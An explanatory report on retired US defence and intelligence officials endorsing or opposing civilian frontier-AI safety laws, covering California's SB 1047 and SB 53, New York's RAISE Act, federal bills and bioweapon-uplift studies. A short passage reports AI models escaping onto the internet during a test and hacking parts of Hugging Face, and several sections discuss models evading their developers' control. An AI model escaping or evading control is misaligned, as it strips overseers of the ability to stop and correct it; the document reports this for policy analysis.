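# Former Defence and Intelligence Officials in the Debate over Civilian AI Safety Law

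## The officials, the laws and the terms

Since 2024, several retired American military officers and former defence and intelligence officials have publicly supported laws that would place safety duties on the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies are civilian, and so are most of their customers. Drawing on their work with weapons and adversaries, the former officials argue that the models could help someone cause a disaster or escape their makers' control. Others with similar careers oppose the laws, often because they expect them to slow the United States in its competition with China. The dispute has taken place in California, New York, Illinois and Congress. By December 2026, all three states had enacted such laws, but Congress had not.

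### Who counts as a former official

The word "official" covers people in different positions. Political appointees, such as assistant secretaries of defence, owe their posts to a president and usually leave with that president. Career civil servants, such as intelligence analysts, stay on from one administration to the next. Military officers hold a rank and keep the title when they retire. In this report, all of them are serving officials while they hold the job, and former officials once they have left it and speak as private citizens.

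Veterans' groups are a separate case because they are membership organisations, whose members may have spent three years repairing trucks or thirty years commanding ships. Legislators learn what a constituency wants when such a group backs a bill, whereas they hope to learn something about weapons from the support of a former weapons programme head.

### What the rules let them say

Nearly all the public endorsements come from people who have left office. The formal rules explain part of this, though less than one might expect. *Political Activities by Members of the Armed Forces* (Department of Defense Directive 1344.10, 2008), the main text for the armed forces, allows members on active duty to express personal opinions on political issues. They may also sign a petition for a specific piece of legislation, provided they do so as private citizens and not as representatives of the armed forces.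 They may write letters to newspapers unless the letters are part of an organised letter-writing campaign, and a letter that identifies its writer as serving should carry a disclaimer.

The prohibitions mostly concern party politics. For example, a member on active duty may not speak at a party gathering or argue on television for a partisan cause. "Partisan" here covers only candidates who represent political parties and issues specifically identified with those parties, so a bill on AI testing with sponsors from both parties would probably not count as partisan.

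A serving colonel could lawfully sign a petition for an AI safety bill, but she would have to leave out her office, and her signature would then carry little more weight than anyone else's. Retirement largely removes that difficulty. The directive still applies to retired members, but subject to other law, they may do what it forbids active-duty members to do, as long as they are out of uniform and give nobody reason to infer official sponsorship. Retired members who run for public office may print their rank in campaign literature if they clearly mark it as retired. The uniform matters in practice. *Rules restrict political activity by DOD personnel* (Miles, 2012) describes defence officials reissuing their guidance in the week that an Army Reserve soldier had appeared in uniform to endorse a candidate.

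Civilian employees come under a different law, the Hatch Act of 1939, which limits partisan activity by federal workers. War on the Rocks' *It's Time to Revise Guidance On Political Activities* points out that the act binds the Defense Department's civilians but not its uniformed members. This law is also aimed at party politics rather than private opinions on a bill.

The larger obstacle for appointees is that they speak for an administration, and the present one dislikes binding rules on AI. President Donald Trump dismissed industry leaders' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An appointee who publicly asked Congress for binding rules would be contradicting the president, who can fire them.

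A second set of rules restricts lobbying after officials leave. Section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2018 created a cooling-off period for senior people leaving the Defense Department. According to DeLacy (2018), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, the period is one year for officers in grades O-7 and O-8 (one- and two-star generals and admirals) and two years for O-9 and above, with matching periods for senior civilians, in addition to older post-employment limits. It was unclear at first which civilians the section covered. DeLacy equated them with named levels of the federal executive pay scale, while Inside Political Law (2018) found no clear guidance in the statute. In March 2020 the department issued an instruction, quoted by Inside Defense, on how to apply the section to retired and former generals and admirals and their civilian equivalents.

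Section 1045 restricts lobbying activities "with respect to the DOD". Former personnel may still lobby Congress, as Inside Political Law noted, and certain executive-branch officials outside the department. A retired general who writes to a governor about a state bill on commercial AI therefore appears to fall outside the restriction, even in the first month of retirement.

### What civilian AI safety legislation is, and three things it is not

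Civilian AI safety legislation means law that places safety duties on companies developing AI for general use. Typical duties are to write and publish a safety plan, test models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents to a public authority and let outsiders check the work. Journalists and the former officials often discuss these laws together with three other kinds of measure.

Rules for military AI govern the armed forces' own systems, for example how much human judgement is required before a weapon fires. The state laws discussed below contain no such rules. New York's statute even excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains.

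Export controls decide who abroad may buy or use the advanced chips that developers train AI models on. They were the most active AI issue in Congress in late 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported a bipartisan push to put chip restrictions into the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. The controls are meant to hold back a rival, and they do not require American companies to test their models before releasing them.

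Voluntary agreements are easy to mistake for legislation because their contents can be nearly identical. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety but is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* records that an executive order of June 2026 also set up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models. This report treats a measure as legislation, and so as part of its subject, if a public authority can fine a company or take it to court for declining to comply.

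### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model behind a leading chatbot is an example, because it can write software, summarise a contract and discuss chemistry. A program that a hospital trains only to read X-rays is not a frontier model, because it does a single task. The most capable models change over time, so legislators need a fixed measure. California and New York both chose computing power, and their laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do this many.

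Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic damage, up to and including human extinction. New York's legal version, as Mondaq sets it out, is more exact. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in one of three ways:

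- the model gives expert-level help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon;
- the model, without human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user in a manner that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that destroyed $1.5 billion of power equipment would meet this definition, but thousands of small frauds committed with a chatbot would not, even if the losses added up to more. The threshold is also far below extinction, so someone who thinks human extinction by AI is a fantasy can still support a law written around fifty casualties. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, used the phrase "critical harm" for the disasters it was meant to prevent.

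Uplift is the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other available tools would give. Suppose someone with no training in biology tries to grow a dangerous pathogen using textbooks and a search engine, and gets stuck at a laboratory step. A model that talks them through the step provides uplift, but one that only repeats the textbook does not, even if the conversation looks alarming. New York's definition of catastrophic risk similarly excludes risk from the release of information that is already publicly available. The comparison with other tools makes uplift hard to measure, and it is central to many disagreements about AI and weapons.

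Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its developers or operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop it. The standard recent example is from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped onto the open internet during an internal test and, as Buchanan describes it, autonomously hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. Unlike uplift, loss of control does not require a person with bad intentions, so it calls for different safeguards.

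### The state laws

The first bill, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to publish and follow written safety protocols, take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harms, build in a way to shut a model down, and undergo yearly third-party audits. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) observed that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, so the bill mostly spelled out the steps needed to meet it. Former security officials were among the bill's supporters. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

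Newsom then convened a working group of experts. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group wrote that evidence had grown of models contributing to "weapons risks for novices and loss of control concerns". *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes the passage. Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on the report for a narrower successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and it legally protects employees who reveal serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that a model causes and has no audit requirement like SB 1047's. It has been in force since January 2026.

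New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state had opened its registration portal by the end of November 2026 and that its attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit.

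Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the California law but adds independent audits of whether companies comply, similar to a requirement Newsom had vetoed in California.

### The federal bills

Congress had a good many proposals by the autumn of 2026. Those that recur in the debate are these:

- The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Frontier developers would have to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent review, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes. The commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a company's AI development in the face of an imminent catastrophic risk. Civil penalties would run to $10 million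 per violation per day, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), and the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also introduced in July. Developers of advanced systems would have to maintain a way of suspending them or shutting them down.
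- The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision.
- A permanent ban on developing superintelligence, announced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The sponsors' summary, as WLRN reports it, sets a lower bar and includes systems that merely match human cognitive performance.
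- Two Senate efforts. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a catastrophic-risk bill, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a bill of their own, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported.

None of these was law in early December 2026. The bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Lau and colleagues relayed a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Much of the rewriting concerned preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency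 Can Erase State AI*).

Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026, hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But Trump will still be able to veto bills, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats both the scope and the timing of any federal statute as uncertain.

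## The endorsement of California's SB 1047

In August 2024 Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, endorsed California's SB 1047. This is the clearest case of former defence officials endorsing a specific civilian AI bill. Both men named the bill, and Senator Wiener cited their statements in his reply to OpenAI on national security. The two statements, as the press printed them, total seven sentences and address only part of the bill.

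### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied only to very large models. The June version covered a new model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that later state laws use, and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysis of *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). It also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing covered model further on new data. A company that used enough computing power to do this would have taken on a developer's duties. The final bill also set a cost threshold of $10 million for fine-tuning (Kohler, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, 2024).

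The duties were there to prevent critical harm, which the June text divided into four categories:

- the creation or use of a CBRN weapon in a manner that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from an AI model autonomously doing something that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it with the necessary intent;
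- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The $500 million threshold did not apply to the weapons category, where harm counted only if it caused mass casualties. For cyberattacks, damage from several related incidents could be added together, so two linked attacks on a power grid that caused $300 million in damage each would have qualified. New York's later law covers only single incidents.

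Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against unauthorised access, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model). Under the June text, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

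Wiener loosened several of these terms in August. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and the attorney general took over the oversight that earlier drafts had given to a new state division. Civil penalties were limited to certain circumstances, such as when someone had actually suffered harm. The start date for audits, however, moved from 2028 in the June text to January 2026 in the later text summarised in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, which required an independent audit every year. The California Legislature also gave the attorney general access to the full audit report on request, but exempted it from public-records requests.

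### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's answer

OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing the bill on 21 August, about a week before it passed. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* mentions that the company also emailed the letter to the press. In the letter, signed by its chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models because they affect national security and competitiveness.

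Kwon argued that CBRN weapons are a national security matter, and that the people who understand them work for federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, and the defence and intelligence agencies. He wrote that if states competed for the same scarce experts, every agency would have fewer of them and policy would become more fragmented. He thought states should instead deal with matters like biased hiring software and deepfakes, and help to build data centres. He also raised competition with China.

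Under SB 1047, companies would have done the testing, private auditors would have checked whether they had complied, and the state attorney general would have gone to court if they had not. California would not have had to evaluate weapons itself, which its attorney general has no laboratory to do. The state would still have needed expert witnesses to prove that a risk was unreasonable, but far fewer people than it would need to run its own testing programme.

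Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office, he said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This was an overstatement, since Kwon had objected to making the attorney general and a state board responsible for protocols on CBRN risks. Wiener was right that Kwon had not called any of the safety duties unworkable, and he pointed out that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to carry out such safety evaluations.

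Wiener agreed that a federal law would be ideal but doubted that Congress would pass one. He noted that California had passed its data privacy law only because it did not wait for Congress. He said he would welcome a strong federal statute even if it displaced his own bill (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024).

He wrote that making companies check whether their models could cause a catastrophe "can only strengthen our national security", and he gave this as the reason Shanahan and Weber had endorsed the bill. He attached what he called their public statements, so the two men may well have written them before OpenAI's letter arrived.

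### What Shanahan and Weber wrote

Shanahan was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In four sentences quoted in Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns*, he calls the bill balanced and says it picks up where the White House's executive order on AI left off. He writes that it addresses the most dangerous near-term risks to civil society and national security at the state level, in "practical and feasible ways". He also expects it to prepare the ground for further talks between the industry and all levels of government, aimed at balancing American innovation against the country's protection.

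Shanahan's endorsement is almost entirely a judgement of the bill's general character. He names no weapon, type of attack or specific provision, and gives no evidence that the risks are near. He implicitly takes a side in the dispute over who should regulate by presenting the state bill as a continuation of the president's order. OpenAI had cited the same order as a reason to leave the matter to federal agencies.

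He ran AI work inside the Defense Department and should know what it takes to test and document such systems in a large organisation, so his view that the bill was feasible deserves some weight. His former post has less bearing on whether a commercial chatbot could help someone build a weapon, or on whether California was the right authority to regulate it.

Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, makes a narrower case in three sentences printed in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*. He writes that if adversaries stole a powerful AI system from a leading laboratory, they would "impose considerable risks on us all". He says developers of the most advanced systems therefore need to take significant cybersecurity precautions, and he is glad that SB 1047 helps to establish them.

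This refers to the bill's duty to protect a model against unauthorised access. That duty also supports the bill's other requirements. A developer can shut down only the copies it controls, so the shutdown requirement does not cover a stolen copy of the model's weights.

Weber does not mention biological weapons, though given his old job one would expect him to warn that a model might help someone make one. Nor does he mention audits, shutdown or liability. His experience is relevant to theft mostly by analogy, since governments also have to keep dangerous materials out of the wrong hands, and his title suggests expertise in weapons more than in computer security. Someone could agree with his whole statement and still oppose SB 1047, for instance because they preferred a short law that dealt only with the theft of models.

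Wiener cited the two men in support of testing for catastrophic harm, but neither statement mentions testing. The statements do show that two former senior defence officials did not share OpenAI's worry about a state law on these risks, or at least did not think it outweighed the law's benefits.

Ten days earlier Wiener had also quoted the former national security adviser Susan Rice. She had told the *New York Times* that the most dangerous technology had never before resided "entirely in the private sector", and that technology companies could not be left to decide the fate of national security without constraint. Her remark supports regulation in general but was not an endorsement of SB 1047, and Wiener did not present it as one.

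### The objections and Wiener's replies

Wiener had quoted Rice in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a point-by-point reply to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's most senior member on the House science committee. Lofgren had sent him the most detailed criticism of the bill four days earlier, on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Other House Democrats soon joined her. Gandhi lists Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and six others in *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter from one of the bill's sponsoring groups. Members of the California delegation took the unusual step of urging Newsom in advance to veto the bill.

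Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements. She wrote that developers had no standardised test for confirming that a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill relied on guidance the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had yet to issue. Wiener cited a detailed NIST draft from July and commitments that companies had made at an international summit in Seoul, and added that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass anything. Lofgren had the stronger argument about testing, because a company cannot determine from a draft on best practice whether its model has passed. But the August amendments weakened her objection, because courts regularly judge whether someone took reasonable care in fields that have no definitive test.

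She also objected that the bill addressed hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored existing harms such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. Wiener replied that California usually handles one problem per bill, and he listed nine other bills then before the legislature on deepfakes, election material, automated decisions and similar subjects.

It was harder to settle whether the larger risks were hypothetical. Wiener insisted that the bill focused on tangible dangers like new pathogens and cyberattacks on the electric grid, not "Terminator" scenarios. He cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named CBRN capabilities as a potential threat from their own models. But Lofgren had a basis for connecting the bill with extinction. The Assembly committee opened its analysis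 with a letter from AI company employees that warned of human extinction, and it praised the bill as a framework for overseeing that risk. The bill's third category of critical harm also concerned models that act autonomously. Support from a general who spoke of near-term risks and a weapons official who spoke of theft helped Wiener by making the bill harder to dismiss as science fiction, but it did not add any evidence of the kind Lofgren wanted.

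Much of the opposition concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing them if they became liable for how others used them, and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model with a "kill switch". In another letter, to the Speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats argued that openness is critical to the transparency and safety of these systems. Kohler reports that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was reportedly developing an AI start-up, made a similar argument and also worried about the bill's effect on academic research.

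Wiener corrected Lofgren by pointing out that the shutdown requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession, and the Assembly committee read it the same way. The requirement would therefore not have affected start-ups using downloaded models. Start-ups using a model on the developer's servers already depended on a company that could withdraw the service. Wiener said less in his letter about liability for misuse by others, though he mentioned that he had amended the bill several times after talking to the open-source community.

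Lofgren and OpenAI both warned that companies would leave California. Wiener answered that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, so moving its headquarters would not exempt a company, and that people had made the same prediction about the privacy law. His answer did not fully address Lofgren's other suggestion, that companies might decline to release some models in California, as Meta had recently done in Europe.

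The trade associations made several of the same points with more emphasis on competitiveness. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) claimed that the bill would weaken national security, whereas Wiener had cited Shanahan's and Weber's support to argue the opposite. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the signatories acknowledged that Wiener's side had amended the bill in good faith, but they objected that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, a basic fault they thought no amendment could fix.

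Weber's statement is more useful against this last objection than against the others. A law against misuse punishes the person who misuses a model, so it can do little about a foreign intelligence service that has stolen one. In that situation, a Californian law can reach only the developer, and it is most useful if it does so before the theft. This reasoning is less persuasive for harms that ordinary American users might cause, because prosecutors can charge them.

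### The votes and the veto

The Senate had passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave its final approval by 29 to 9 (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Opposition in the Senate therefore grew between its two votes, even though Wiener had publicised the endorsements in the meantime. But the bill's text and the amount of lobbying had also changed, so the totals cannot show how much effect the two short statements had.

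Wiener's two announcements of the votes list Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, first among the bill's supporters, and neither mentions Shanahan or Weber. The same is true of his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Wiener seems to have used the former officials to answer one opponent on one subject, and the scientists to make the general case.

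The two men were also part of a large and varied coalition. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement of support in September. Anthropic gave the bill measured support after Wiener adopted some of its amendments, and said that serious misuse might be only one to three years away. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters of the bill, lists more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and over 4,000 callers to the governor's office among the bill's other supporters. With so many supporters, it would have been hard to credit the two former defence officials even if Newsom had signed the bill.

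Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He thought any framework should be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities develop.

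Newsom's veto message names none of the bill's endorsers, but he sided with Wiener on the question OpenAI had raised. He disagreed with the view that the state had no role in regulating the technology's "potential national security implications", and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. Shanahan had implied the same. Nothing in the message connects the two men's views, and Newsom could easily have reached his own independently, as governor of the state where most of the leading companies are based.

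The endorsements did little to answer Newsom's objections. Neither man discussed the $100 million threshold or compared large models with small ones, and neither supplied the empirical analysis Newsom wanted. Wiener thought the veto message was inconsistent because Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and regretted that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while he could still change the text.

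There is some reason to doubt that the threshold was decisive for Newsom, since SB 53, which he signed a year later, also relies on computing power. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 more in omitting audits and new liability, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more than the use of computing power as the measure.

### Endorsements of the later state laws

Senator Scott Wiener argued for SB 53 differently. His office cited the report of Newsom's expert working group and the companies' own accounts of "concerning capability jumps", and described the bill as putting existing voluntary commitments into law. By then he could quote the developers on the risks, so he had less need of outside authorities. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener predicted that third-party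 audits, which he had to drop, could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

It is unclear whether any former defence official endorsed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315. Shanahan and Weber supported SB 1047, but their statements were not about these later laws, which impose different duties.

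## The argument from weapons of mass destruction

Weber's endorsement of SB 1047 dealt with theft. Other former officials have argued that an AI model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall has made this case at the greatest length. She was homeland security adviser to President Joe Biden from 2021 to 2025 and had worked for decades on preventing the use and spread of nuclear weapons. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, call for a federal law that would make developers test their models for biological dangers. Their reasoning has four steps:

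1. Frontier models can help people build CBRN weapons.
2. Some of these people are ones whom defence and intelligence services cannot deter, or cannot detect in time.
3. The developers would bear only a small part of the cost of an attack.
4. Voluntary testing is therefore not enough, and the law should require it.

Other former officials usually state one or two of these steps and take the rest for granted.

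### Who makes the argument

Susan Rice's remark about dangerous technology in private hands, which Senator Wiener quoted to Lofgren, mainly concerns the companies' freedom to regulate themselves. Rice, who later signed a public statement on superintelligence, made the remark to the columnist Nicholas Kristof for *A.I. May Save Us, or May Construct Viruses to Kill Us*, published in July 2024. It had little to do with the viruses in the title. In Deccan Herald's reprint, *Artificial intelligence may save us or may construct viruses to kill us*, it follows a passage on deepfake pornography and the companies' poor record of governing themselves. Rice assumes that AI is already the most dangerous technology, but people who still consider nuclear weapons the most dangerous can accept her call to constrain the companies.

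Jason Matheny, the president of the think tank RAND and a former director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, made the claim about weapons in the same column. He told Kristof that it might now be possible to use AI to develop a virus that could kill millions, for less than $100,000. A vaccine or antiviral drug in response could cost billions.

Philip Zelikow, who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, told the Hoover Institution that checking the safety of private AI products becomes a national security task once the risks are catastrophic. He gave the example of a product enabling something that might kill thousands. This threshold is useful, though it leaves open whether any product has reached it.

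The argument has also spread beyond former officials. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks and the technology executives Schmidt and Wang warn that the spread of AI systems with a virologist's skills would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

The former officials are not fully independent of one another. Matheny was a core adviser to Sherwood-Randall's study, and Rice's Department of Defense biography lists her as a senior adviser to RAND. Their agreement therefore counts for somewhat less than if they had reached it separately.

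### How much the models help

In an interview with Jack Goldsmith, *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, Sherwood-Randall said that work on bioweapons used to take a doctorate and a secret government laboratory, and that people can now do it with "a laptop and an AI account". But when Goldsmith, a law professor who had advised on her study, asked how much more power the models give a lone attacker, she said she could not quantify it. The study is more guarded than her "laptop" remark, describing practical laboratory skill as the critical remaining barrier, one that information from an AI model does not currently replace.

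The early evidence hardly supported even the weaker form. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams planned biological attacks on paper, some with a language model and some without. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. This result fits poorly with what RAND's president told Kristof that year, although he may have been thinking of other evidence or of where the technology was heading. The exercise used models from late 2023, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues reasonably call it dated.

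Later models do far better on written tests. In a 2026 experiment that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe, novices with access to language models answered virology and molecular biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. In April 2026 the testing organisation SecureBio reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had outscored every human expert who took its test of practical virology.

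People who can answer a question about an experiment may still be unable to make it work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do the work in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. The models ran without the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous answers, so the public versions would probably have helped no more than these did.

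Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), which was not a significant difference. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI access cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

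The AI group did get further before failing. More of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at one basic task, growing cells, about six days sooner. But their confidence that the models were helping fell during the study, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial does not prove that the models are harmless. With so few successes, it had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case at the frontier. In one respect the trial made the task easier for its novices, because it gave them a working laboratory and a stock of materials that an attacker would have to obtain. A group of experts and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent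 without. Both predictions were too high, which is a reason to be cautious about expert intuition in this field.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues leave this trial out when they weigh the uplift studies. A footnote in that passage cites a commentary on the trial by one of its senior authors, but only to support a sentence about another laboratory study, which had ten participants. The omission matters because the trial is the largest public test of the barrier they call critical.

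Newer models have since changed the picture, at least by their makers' own account. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and the tests it has run on it. Anthropic's card of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report it, distinguishes two levels of danger:

- CB-1 concerns known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic classified the two models as having this capability.
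- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic judged that the models fell short of it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought they could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and make them more likely to succeed.

In June, Anthropic rated the remaining catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model, with significant uncertainty. It had given a clearer "no" on these weapons two months earlier, in the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

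The June card also describes an exercise in which pairs of generalist biologists used the models to design laboratory protocols for a beneficial task. Expert graders rated the protocols as comparable to or better than those of specialist teams. One pair spent about sixteen hours on a task that the graders thought might otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. The models still invented citations, lost track of constraints over long sessions and recovered badly from errors.

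These findings are compatible with the trial's, because Anthropic's biologists already had training and produced designs on paper, while Hong and colleagues' novices had to get laboratory work to succeed. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts gain more because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models that would show whether the CB-1 judgement is right. Present evidence for uplift is fairly strong for people with some scientific training who need help with planning, and weak for beginners.

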